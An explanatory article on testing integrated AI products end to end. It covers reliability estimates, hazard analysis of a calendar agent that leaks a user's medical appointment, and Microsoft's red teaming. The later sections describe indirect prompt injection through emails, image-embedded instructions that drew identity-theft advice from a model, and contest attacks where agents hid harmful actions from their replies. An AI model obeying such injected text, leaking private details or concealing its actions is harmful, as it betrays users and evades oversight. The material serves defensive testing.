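# Testing integrated AI products as a whole

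## What an integrated AI product is and what it means to test it whole

An integrated AI product is software that combines one or more machine-learning models with other parts, such as a search index that supplies documents, tools that send emails or move money, filters that check text on its way in or out, and a lot of ordinary code. Customer-support assistants, coding agents and the driving software of robotaxis are examples. Testing such a product whole means running the assembled product through the same entry points its users have, then judging its output or the changes it makes in the world.

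The technical name for an integrated AI product is *compound AI system*. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces the term to a 2024 Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), by Chen, Davis, Zaharia and colleagues, restates the definition: a compound AI system handles AI tasks through several interacting components. A single statistical model that does the whole job in one call would not qualify. The term is used loosely, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) lists multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs as overlapping labels.

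### Models, components, products and people

A *model* is the trained network by itself. A *component* is one separately built or replaceable part of the product, and may or may not contain a model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts components into AI models, deterministic algorithms that dispatch requests and enforce constraints, and tools such as databases or code execution. Control logic determines which component handles an input and what context that component receives.

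A model that fills several roles in a system can do better in some than in others. Chen and colleagues built a two-part system for answering questions about a table of small arithmetic tasks. One part had to find the task with a given ID, and the other had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task, but when solving, it treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved tasks without error but picked the wrong one from the table. Each model did poorly when it filled both roles, but the system got every question right when Claude found the tasks and Gemini solved them.

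The *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that manages its prompts, context, memory and tool calls. (A tool call is a structured request by the model to run outside software, together with the result.) The harness is a component of the product, and changing it can change how well the model performs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. The model resolved 63.5% of the issues on average in their own minimal harness and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym.

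An *interface* is the point at which one component hands data or instructions to another. A *guardrail* is a component that blocks, edits or flags inputs, outputs or actions. A *trace* is the ordered record of a run's messages, retrieved text, tool calls and results. Bjarnason and colleagues call it a trajectory.

An integrated AI product is a compound AI system plus whatever ships with it, such as accounts, screens, databases and payment links. A tester also has to decide which of the people around the product to include in the test. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that carried out identity checks for a consumer credit product in the United States. Human reviewers handled about one case in five, and a person had to approve every policy document before the agent could retrieve it. Testing only the software would have left out both groups, even though the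 product depended on them.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

A hypothetical shop runs a support assistant with four components. A retriever searches the shop's policy documents, a language model reads what the retriever found and drafts a reply, an output filter checks the reply, and a refund tool pays the customer when the model calls it.

A *component test* examines one part of the product alone, with the rest absent or replaced by a stand-in. The testers might give the retriever several hundred questions for which they already know the right document, or call the refund tool with made-up orders against a dummy payment service. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole product, starting from what the customer does. The tester types a complaint into the chat window, then reads both the reply and the shop's ledger, because the reply may promise a refund that the tool never paid.

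Tests of two or three joined parts, which software engineers call integration tests, fall between component tests and whole-product tests. The retriever and the model can run together with the refund tool switched off, or the model can call the tool while the documents stay fixed. Each arrangement tests one interface, so a failure has fewer possible causes. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) of the consultancy Thoughtworks arrange the levels of testing in a five-layer pyramid, from schema checks that involve no model call up to business outcomes. Tests higher in the pyramid cost more, and their failures are harder to trace to a cause. Badagi and colleagues still call whole-workflow tests mandatory, because a retriever that returns accurate documents and a model that writes sound prose can together produce a fabricated answer. How far component tests can replace whole-product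 tests remains in dispute.

A product can fail often even when each of its parts scores well. Suppose each of the shop's four parts succeeds in 95% of refund conversations, and a conversation goes right only if all four succeed. If the failures are independent, the whole product succeeds in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of conversations, and nearly one customer in five gets a bad result.

However, the parts may not fail independently. If all four fail on the same 5% of conversations, perhaps because those are in a language none of them handles, the product still succeeds in 95%. If their failures never coincide, it succeeds in only 80%. The four scores therefore only place the product's success rate between 80% and 95%, and finding the actual rate requires running the parts together.

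These figures hold only if the testers measured each part on the inputs it receives inside the product. *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, by Hamlet, Mason and Woit, treats this as the central problem for ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on its operational profile, the mix of inputs it receives, and that mix is different inside a system than in testing. In the paper's worked example, a component takes whole numbers and fails on 10% of inputs at or below zero, none from 1 to 100, and 2% of those above 100. When it follows a component that outputs square roots, about three-quarters of its inputs exceed 100 and none is negative, so it succeeds about 98.5% of the time. If it followed a component that emitted only negative numbers, the same code would succeed 90% of the time.

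Hamlet and colleagues propose that a component's developer publish a failure rate for each class of input, which the system designer then weights by the mix of inputs the component will receive. This is workable when the inputs are whole numbers, but the classes are much harder to define when the input is a customer's complaint with five retrieved documents attached.

Without the premise, even the 80% floor no longer holds. Suppose the shop's engineers tested the refund tool with amounts written as 49.90, but the model always puts a currency sign in front. If the tool can't read the sign, it can pass 95% of its tests while the assistant never pays a refund.

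Guardrails show a milder version of the same effect. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five model-based guardrails 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia passages attached, the way a retrieval product attaches documents. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes overturned a correct verdict. When the guardrails judged replies instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed. A product can avoid some of these changes by giving the guardrail only the question and the reply, but testing the guardrail on queries alone doesn't test how the product passes text to it.

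### A failure with no faulty part

The shop's assistant can also fail while every part meets its specification. Suppose the shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30, but the old policy page is still in the index. A customer asks to return an item 45 days after buying it. The retriever fetches the old page, which is highly relevant to the question. The model summarises the page faithfully and concludes that a refund is due. The filter finds no insults or personal data in the reply and lets it through. The refund tool receives a valid order and amount, and issues the refund.

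This story is plausible because retrieval usually ranks documents by how closely they match the wording of the query, and a document that replaces another often has different wording. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a vulnerability in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The search brings up the original disclosure, but the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents.

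The model is unlikely to make up for an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, 70 of them in platform policy. It counted an answer as flipped only if the model got it right unaided and wrong after seeing a genuine but outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of the Llama answers and 37% of the Qwen answers flipped. An explicit instruction to follow it raised the rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, flipped on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly. When the documents were up to date, the models agreed with them in 97% to 100% of trials. A component test of the shop's model would reward following the supplied document, but here that behaviour causes the errors. The shop is worse off than the benchmark, because a general-purpose model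 has probably never seen the shop's returns policy and so has no correct answer of its own.

Dates alone changed the models' answers only a little. When the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly on all 50 items that Ahmed and colleagues tested. This suggests that the shop should send the period of validity across the interface along with the text. Checking where a document came from would not help, because a revoked policy is the owner's own record and passes every check of origin, as *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) observes of agent memory.

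The identity-checking agent in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* failed this way. The compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new document, but the person responsible had not yet approved it, so the agent kept retrieving the old version and putting customers through a check they no longer needed. Operational monitoring missed the problem, and internal audit found it. It is hard to name a broken component, because the approval step was there to keep bad documents out and was working as intended. This is only one deployment, described by people who worked on it.

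The shop should have specified that its retriever return the policy in force, and once the team has written that requirement down, a component test can check it. But the requirement becomes apparent only when somebody asks what the product must do for the customer. The lender did restrict its agent to approved documents, and a gap still opened between a change of policy and a signature.

An end-to-end test can also miss such a failure. If the testers took their expected answers from the old page, the wrong refund counts as a pass. If they built a test index with only current pages, the failure never occurs. To catch it, they need to test with the real index, including its outdated pages, and check the answers against a source outside the product for the current policy.

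### How many runs

If testers run 300 refund conversations from end to end and all of them go right, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With only 30 clean runs, it is 10%. For a shop with 10,000 refund conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong ones. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

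The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conversations resemble the ones customers will have. Testing three hundred rewordings of one question bounds the failure rate for little beyond that question.

Repeating the same conversation shows how much the results vary by chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same complaint can end in a refund one day and a refusal the next. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not eliminate the variation, because the computing hardware and the outside environment also introduce some. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on the 500 coding issues, for 60,000 runs in all. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the spread persisted at temperature zero. If two versions are each tested only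 once, an improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

A steady average can hide variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, repeated one configuration five times, and its overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Results seem to vary most in products with many joined parts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in real business software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same personnel-grievance workflow three times. One attempt earned no points, while another completed a whole stage before it stalled. Variation was highest on tasks that spanned several applications, where each extra decision gives two runs another chance to diverge.

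Two measures distinguish these cases. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* do. For one coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a single attempt succeeded on 34.4% of issues, at least one attempt in five on 52.9%, and all five on only 15.5%. A programmer who can run the tests and try again may care about pass@k. The shop should care about pass^k, since a customer with a valid claim gets one conversation and a wrong payment can't be taken back. pass^k is a strict measure. A conversation that goes right in nine of ten recorded runs contributes only one half to pass^5, because half of the possible sets of five runs include the bad one.

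Repeating a single conversation is a weak way to bound a failure rate. Five repeats without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 45% failure rate for that conversation. A tester with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between trying many different conversations, which bounds the overall failure rate, and repeating a few, which exposes the unstable ones.

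## A hazard analysis of a calendar agent

A test reveals a failure only if someone runs the conversation that triggers it. Hazard analysis helps testers choose those conversations. Before running any tests, analysts work out from a product's design how it could cause harm. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in a handbook for practising engineers. Engineers use it on aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI products.

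In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and how each failure affects the whole. This works well for pumps and valves, but an FMEA of the shop assistant would probably miss the outdated returns page, because no part failed.

Leveson and Thomas give a similar case from spaceflight. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and its software was meant to shut off the engines as soon as the sensors detected it. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA is designed to catch such cases by examining each command that a person or component gives and the circumstances in which it would do harm.

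### The four steps

The analysts begin with losses and hazards. A *loss* is any outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, a data leak or a ruined reputation. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss in bad enough surroundings. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether people die also depends on the wind and where the nearest town is, which the plant's engineers don't control. "Brake failure" isn't a hazard in this sense because it describes one part and is only a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each one gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.

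Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions down to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions based on its *process model*, its picture of the current situation, which may be wrong.

The analysts then go through every control action in the diagram and ask when it would create a hazard. There are four ways it can:

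- The controller does not give the command when the situation needs it.
- The controller gives the command when it shouldn't, or gives it with the wrong content.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or out of order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Each entry in the resulting table is an *unsafe control action* and names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because an aircraft's automatic brakes must engage after landing, but engaging them during a normal take-off is dangerous.

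Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could arise, or how a correct command could be lost or altered in transit. For example, the wheels may slide on a wet runway after landing and barely turn, so the controller's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne and the brakes stay off.

### The leaked appointment

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to a small agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has three tools: one lists all calendar events with their details, one changes an event, and one sends an email. In their example, a user books an "STD treatment appointment" for noon to 1 PM the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at noon and offers to move it to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then discloses the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues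 about the change.

The leak involves no attacker, and every tool works. A second language model that filters outgoing emails might catch the leak, but Doshi and colleagues point out that somebody would first have to anticipate the problem, and the filter could still fail to recognise a sensitive title.

The analysis starts with what each stakeholder values and defines a loss as harm to it. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. These losses lead to two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential event details and must leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises sharing it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

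A model can interpret requirements like these in many ways, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite both as rules that a program could enforce. The first rule labels all details of an event as private from people who are not attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. The user can confirm or change the privacy labels. The second rule requires one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

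They propose four kinds of enforcement:

- A *blocklist* denies a flow outright, such as private data going into an email.
- A *mustlist* demands a step, such as one email per attendee after each change.
- An *allowlist* lets safe steps through without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- *Confirmation* asks the user about unclear or high-stakes cases, such as including private information in an email.

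A program outside the model would check every tool call against these lists before letting it run. The program would need a way to identify private data, so Doshi and colleagues also propose requiring every tool to have labels stating what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy.

The privacy rule has an advantage over a filter because nobody has to recognise that "STD treatment" is sensitive. Bob isn't attending that event, so he isn't allowed to see any of it. But it is hard to decide what counts as derived from the event. Once the agent has listed the user's events, all of them are in the model's context and can influence everything it writes. On a strict reading, even the new meeting time derives from the appointment, since the appointment is why the meeting moved. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks all emails after the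 agent has listed events. That would prevent the leak, but an agent that must list events to find a conflict could then never email Bob about the change. They also suggest masking unrelated events before the agent writes the email, which is more workable.

They checked the idea with Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. It still found useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, so the rules were not preventing leaks by blocking everything.

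However, the check covered a formal model of the tools and labels, without a language model. It assumes that the labels are right and the enforcing program works, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet built that program. A shop that bought such an agent would still have to test the assembled product.

### The emails that could do harm

Doshi and colleagues move from losses to requirements without drawing a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions. The rest of this analysis fills in those steps for the email tool as an illustration and is not part of their paper.

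The user is at the top of the control structure and gives the agent instructions and approvals. The agent controls the calendar through the tool that changes events, and it controls what attendees know through the email tool. It gets feedback from the event list and the tools' replies. Even this simple diagram shows a gap in the feedback, because the agent has no tool for reading email. If Bob replies that he can't make 3 PM, the agent won't find out unless the calendar records his answer.

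This analysis needs only two hazards. In H1, a person has details of an event they are not attending. In H2, an attendee's beliefs about a meeting differ from the calendar.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Do the two specifications prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves a meeting and does not email one of the attendees. | H2 | Yes |
| Wrongly given | The agent emails Bob about the move and mentions an appointment he isn't attending. | H1 | Yes |
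| Wrongly given | The agent emails Bob a new time that differs from the one in the calendar. | H2 | No |
| Wrongly given | The agent announces a move after the calendar has rejected it. | H2 | No |
| Wrong time or order | The agent emails Bob after he has set out for the original meeting. | H2 | No |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because sending an email is a single act. | – | – |

Leveson and Thomas reserve the duration type for commands that continue over time, such as braking. It would apply here if the agent sent reminders until someone cancelled them.

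Three of the five unsafe emails satisfy both specifications. An email with the wrong time contains nothing private and directly follows the change. Read literally, the second specification requires an email even after a rejected change, because it applies to every call to the tool. The requirement to notify people "promptly" became a rule about the order of calls, which sets no time limit. The team could close these gaps by requiring that each email match the calendar's current entry and be sent within, say, a minute of the change.

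The user's approval is also a control action. In the example, the agent asked only whether to move the meeting, so the user agreed without seeing the email. Asking the user to approve the email's text would address that but would add another prompt. People who get too many prompts learn to click "yes" without reading, a problem that Doshi and colleagues raise.

### Turning a loss scenario into a test

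In one plausible loss scenario for the leak, the event list returns every event in full without marking what Bob may see, and the model writes a polite note explaining why the meeting moved. In another, the agent writes a harmless note, but the email tool automatically attaches the user's schedule for the day.

A single end-to-end test can cover both. The tester puts a noon meeting with Bob on a calendar, books a medical appointment for the same hour and agrees to the move. The test passes if Bob receives exactly one email, the time in it matches the calendar, and neither the text nor any attachment reveals anything about the appointment. The tester has to read the email in Bob's mailbox to catch the attached schedule, because the text the agent passed to the tool would look fine.

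Testers could vary the scenario by giving the appointment a title that sounds harmless, such as "Follow-up with Dr Lee", since a model may withhold an obviously medical title but repeat a vague one. They should also include a conflict with nothing private in it, because an agent that never sends emails would pass every privacy test.

Running such tests supplies the failure rate missing from the analysis. Suppose the agent leaks in 2% of cases where a private appointment displaces a meeting, and one rescheduling in 50 is of that kind. If leaks happen only in those cases, one in 2,500 reschedulings leaks something. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, testers would need about 7,500 runs if they sampled ordinary reschedulings at random, but only about 150 if they ran just this scenario. Because the 2% applies only to this scenario, the team also needs usage data on how often it occurs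 to estimate how often users will experience a leak.

STPA excludes likelihood by design. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and they argue that people are poor at estimating the probability of rare events and that software doesn't fail at random the way hardware does. A team can still set priorities, because each unsafe control action traces back to a loss and the stakeholders can rank the losses. But two scenarios that lead to the same loss rank equally, even if one happens daily and the other once in ten years.

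### What changes for other AI products

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three different kinds of AI system. The first was a linear regression model, under development at a Dutch hospital, that warns of late-onset sepsis (a severe infection) in premature babies. The second was a reinforcement-learning controller that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third was a group of text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. The researchers used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

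The four steps still applied, but the list of losses had to be longer. For the image tools, it included loss of creativity, diversity and accessibility, which don't appear in a typical analysis of an aircraft. Rismani and colleagues also drew the system's boundary around the work of developing and using a model, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns.

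This choice exposed a hazard in the sepsis model's training data, which might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could score well on held-out records and still give no early warning, since its best evidence would arrive after the doctor suspected sepsis.

The control diagrams also needed to be more flexible. A sepsis alert normally advises the physician, but if the hospital requires physicians to act on it, the alert becomes a controller. In the insulin system, the algorithm controls the dose while the patient goes about the day. Identifying unsafe control actions needed little change, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on its timing. Rismani and colleagues added a class of loss scenarios in which a system's abilities change through retraining, updates or wider use and outgrow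 the existing safeguards.

They argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find acceptable accuracy while a clinician who overtrusts or misreads an alert still misdiagnoses a baby. This is a sound argument for including clinicians in the test, but it has not yet been tested, because the hospital was running the model without letting clinicians act on it.

### How much depends on the analyst

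In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three system-safety methods to a coding agent that a leading AI company uses internally, working from a generic version they reconstructed from public documents. They did not use FMEA because it catalogues the failures of individual parts. They also rejected fault trees, which have the same limitation and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

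Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines documents that describe how an organisation intends to run a system, looking for missing roles and feedback. It found that the public documents name someone who can widen the agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. STPA produced a case in which the oversight team orders the agent to stop only after it has done damage, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning sits in a queue. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for trouble that builds up from normal variation in everyday work. One finding was that reviewers who read the agent's explanation of its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

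Each method found a different kind of problem. Carlucci and colleagues expect that even different analysts using the same method "would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazard sets". They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, but they did not measure the variation by giving the same case to several teams. If they are right, a short list of hazards from one team is weak evidence that a product is safe. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, compare their lists.

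Language models could supply more lists with little effort. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes omissions harder. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and unsafe type, which the model must either fill or justify leaving empty. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

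Filling every slot does not guarantee a complete analysis, because the model itself writes the list of controllers and actions. If it omits the email tool, no slot for email exists. Tetteh and colleagues also list typical errors of tools that generate such analyses, including invented safety standards and constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It is also difficult to compare two models' analyses. The first method Tetteh and colleagues used reported total disagreement when the models had only used different names for the same controllers.

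### Whether STPA finds what testing misses

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods of analysis, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, often involving software and no broken part. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that the system had had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. These results are encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas promote the method, and they compare it with other kinds of analysis, not with testing.

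The AI studies don't settle the question either. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model, Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with experts, and Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice.

In the calendar example, a tester could have found the leak by booking a doctor's appointment over a meeting. STPA makes it more likely that somebody tries this. Ordinary tests can't find some other problems. For example, no conversation with a coding agent would reveal that nobody has the authority to narrow its deployment.

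Testing also finds problems that a control diagram doesn't show. An analyst could easily list "the agent emails the wrong time" as a hazard, but nobody could have worked out from a diagram that the model in Chen and colleagues' experiment would compare two decimals wrongly. A fair comparison of the two methods would give one team the design documents and another the running product, then check both teams' lists of hazards against the incidents the product later has.

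## Microsoft's red teaming of more than 100 AI products

Red teaming is a form of testing in which people act as someone who might misuse a system and look for ways to make it cause harm. The name comes from war games such as Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems. A red team usually starts from the running product and needs to find only one route to a loss, whereas a hazard analysis starts from the product's design and tries to list every route.

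Computer-security specialists mostly agree on what "red teaming" means. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes people with hacking skills trying to get past the defences of a specific target. The term is used more loosely in AI. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. Read strictly, that definition would exclude Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members test their own employer's products.

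Red teaming overlaps with penetration testing, in which testers search an agreed set of computers for technical weaknesses such as an unpatched server. A red team starts with an adversary's goal and may reach it by other means, such as a phishing email to an employee. AI red teamers also pose as ordinary users with no bad intent, because a chatbot's reply can harm a person in distress even when there is no attacker.

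A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the replies. It lets testers compare models on equal terms, but it covers only harms that someone has already written questions for. Microsoft's team examined how a language model could automate a scam when combined with persuasion tactics and software that converts between speech and text. That harm comes from the combination, so it would be hard to test with a list of prompts.

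### What the team tested

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018. In January 2025 it published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a white paper on more than 80 operations that covered more than 100 products up to October 2024. According to *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, in the trade publication SC Media, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its assistants. About three-quarters of the products were therefore not bare models, though these figures don't show where the team found flaws.

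The team describes each finding in five parts: the system tested, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's techniques, the weakness that lets those techniques work, and the resulting impact. The table shows two cases in this form.

| Part | Email assistant | Video-processing application |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | An application that processes uploaded videos with generative AI |
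| Actor | A scammer who knows the user's address | A malicious user |
| Technique | Instructions hidden in an email | A specially made video file |
| Weakness | The model doesn't reliably tell instructions from data | An outdated software component |
| Impact | The user follows a harmful link and loses data | The attacker reaches internal resources |

In the email case, the user asks for a summary of the day's messages, and the product puts the scammer's text into the model's context along with the other emails. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the link appears in a summary that the user has reason to trust. Security researchers call this an *indirect prompt injection* because the scammer never talks to the assistant.

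One attack can also exploit several weaknesses. Here they include the model's confusion and the product's display of a stranger's link in its own summary. The product team could remove links from summaries without changing the model.

### Starting from the impact

Impact comes last in the scheme, but the team starts there. It asks how the product could harm someone, then works backwards to how an attacker or an ordinary user could cause that harm. A tester could give a language model endless odd inputs, and most of the odd outputs don't matter. The list of impacts is much shorter and depends on what the product is for. The same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise medical records in another, so an error that is harmless in the first can be dangerous in the second.

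For the email assistant, one impact is that private messages leave the mailbox. The testers work backwards and ask how the messages could get out, perhaps through a link the user clicks or an email the assistant sends. They then ask what text could make the assistant produce that link or email, and who could put that text in front of it. Anyone who can email the user could do so. STPA also starts from losses, but its analysts then check every control action in a diagram, while red teamers follow whichever route looks promising. Red teaming is quicker but more likely to miss a route.

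Working backwards also steers testers away from needlessly complex attacks. Researchers often use *gradient-based* attacks, which use a model's internals to calculate which changes to the input will mislead it most. Microsoft's team argues that real attackers more often choose simple methods, such as stretching a company's logo so that an automatic phishing detector misses it. In one operation, the team wrote instructions on top of an image and got a model that reads pictures to give advice on identity theft, which it otherwise refused to do. A test that used only typed text would have missed this weakness.

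### A flaw outside the model

The video-processing application used an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, with a known vulnerability unrelated to machine learning. The flaw allowed *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, including to machines that outsiders can't reach. By uploading a malicious video, an attacker could potentially have reached internal resources and gained greater privileges.

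No test of the model would have revealed this flaw, because the attack doesn't involve the model. But the finding is weaker evidence for red teaming than it looks, because a routine scan that compares a product's components with a list of known vulnerabilities can flag an old copy of FFmpeg with almost no effort. The scan doesn't show how much damage the flaw could do, though. That depends on which machines the server can reach and what it is allowed to do there, so somebody has to examine the assembled system.

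### What testers learn from outside

A tester who sends an email to the assistant's mailbox tests every step between the mailbox and the user's screen. For the attack to work, the mail system has to deliver the message, the assistant has to pick it up, the model has to follow the hidden instructions, and any output filter has to let the link through. Pasting the hostile text into the model's prompt tests only the third step. This can make the product look worse than it is, for example if the product strips out links, or better, since She and colleagues found that attaching even harmless documents changed guardrails' verdicts.

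Testing from outside can also find problems with databases and permissions. Suppose the hypothetical shop's assistant reads orders through a single account that can see every customer's data. A customer who types in a neighbour's order number then receives the neighbour's address. The model has answered the question, and the database has returned a valid record. A tester can find this flaw by logging in as one customer and asking about another's order.

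However, outside testers often can't tell why an attack failed. If the summary comes back without the link, the mail filter may have deleted the message, or the model may have ignored the instructions this time. The difference matters because a filter that recognised the wording may miss a rephrased version. To find out, the testers need the trace or the ability to switch the filter off and try again, a method that the section on ablation describes.

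They also can't turn their results into a failure rate. Red teamers deliberately choose unusual inputs and change them after each failed attempt, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply. Ten successes in 200 attempts show that an attack is possible but give little indication of how often customers will encounter it. Two hundred failed attempts don't bound the risk either, because the next attacker may try something else. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* calls the *threat model*, the assumptions about who might do what harm, the core design choice because it determines which tests are in scope. If the threat model for the email assistant includes only hostile strangers, nobody will test what a colleague with access to a shared calendar could do.

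### PyRIT and human testers

Microsoft's team also released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source toolkit that automates parts of red teaming. Such tools write variations of a prompt, run attacks and score the replies. Their main advantage is that they can easily repeat an attack hundreds of times. If a hidden instruction works in 2% of runs, a person who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work.

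Microsoft still considers human testers necessary, partly because someone has to judge the replies. A language model can recognise hate speech fairly well but is less reliable at judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Most models were trained mainly on English text, so testers who know other languages and cultures have to work out what counts as harmful elsewhere. People also have to assess how a chatbot responds to a user in distress.

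A tool can also narrow the search without anyone noticing. CSET points out that a tool's supported inputs, bundled data and use of automation amount to a built-in threat model. A tool that only types into chat windows could send the video application a million prompts without ever uploading a file.

Microsoft treats red teaming as the first step, before measuring and managing harms. The red team reports risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The red team recommends repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. These are meant to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The team doesn't expect them to make a product impossible to attack.

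### Public competitions

Companies have also opened red teaming to the public. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest on Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where people compete for money to make AI systems misbehave. In the paper's example, a user persuades an assistant over several turns to call a tool that fetches another patient's medical records. A records system that checked who was asking would block the request even after the user had misled the model.

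A later contest on the same platform focused on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario gave the agent a normal task and marked one place where the attacker could insert text, such as an email or a web page.

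In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, so the summary looks ordinary. Testers who read only the reply would miss the attack, so the organisers used a program to check the agent's actions and a language model to judge its reply.

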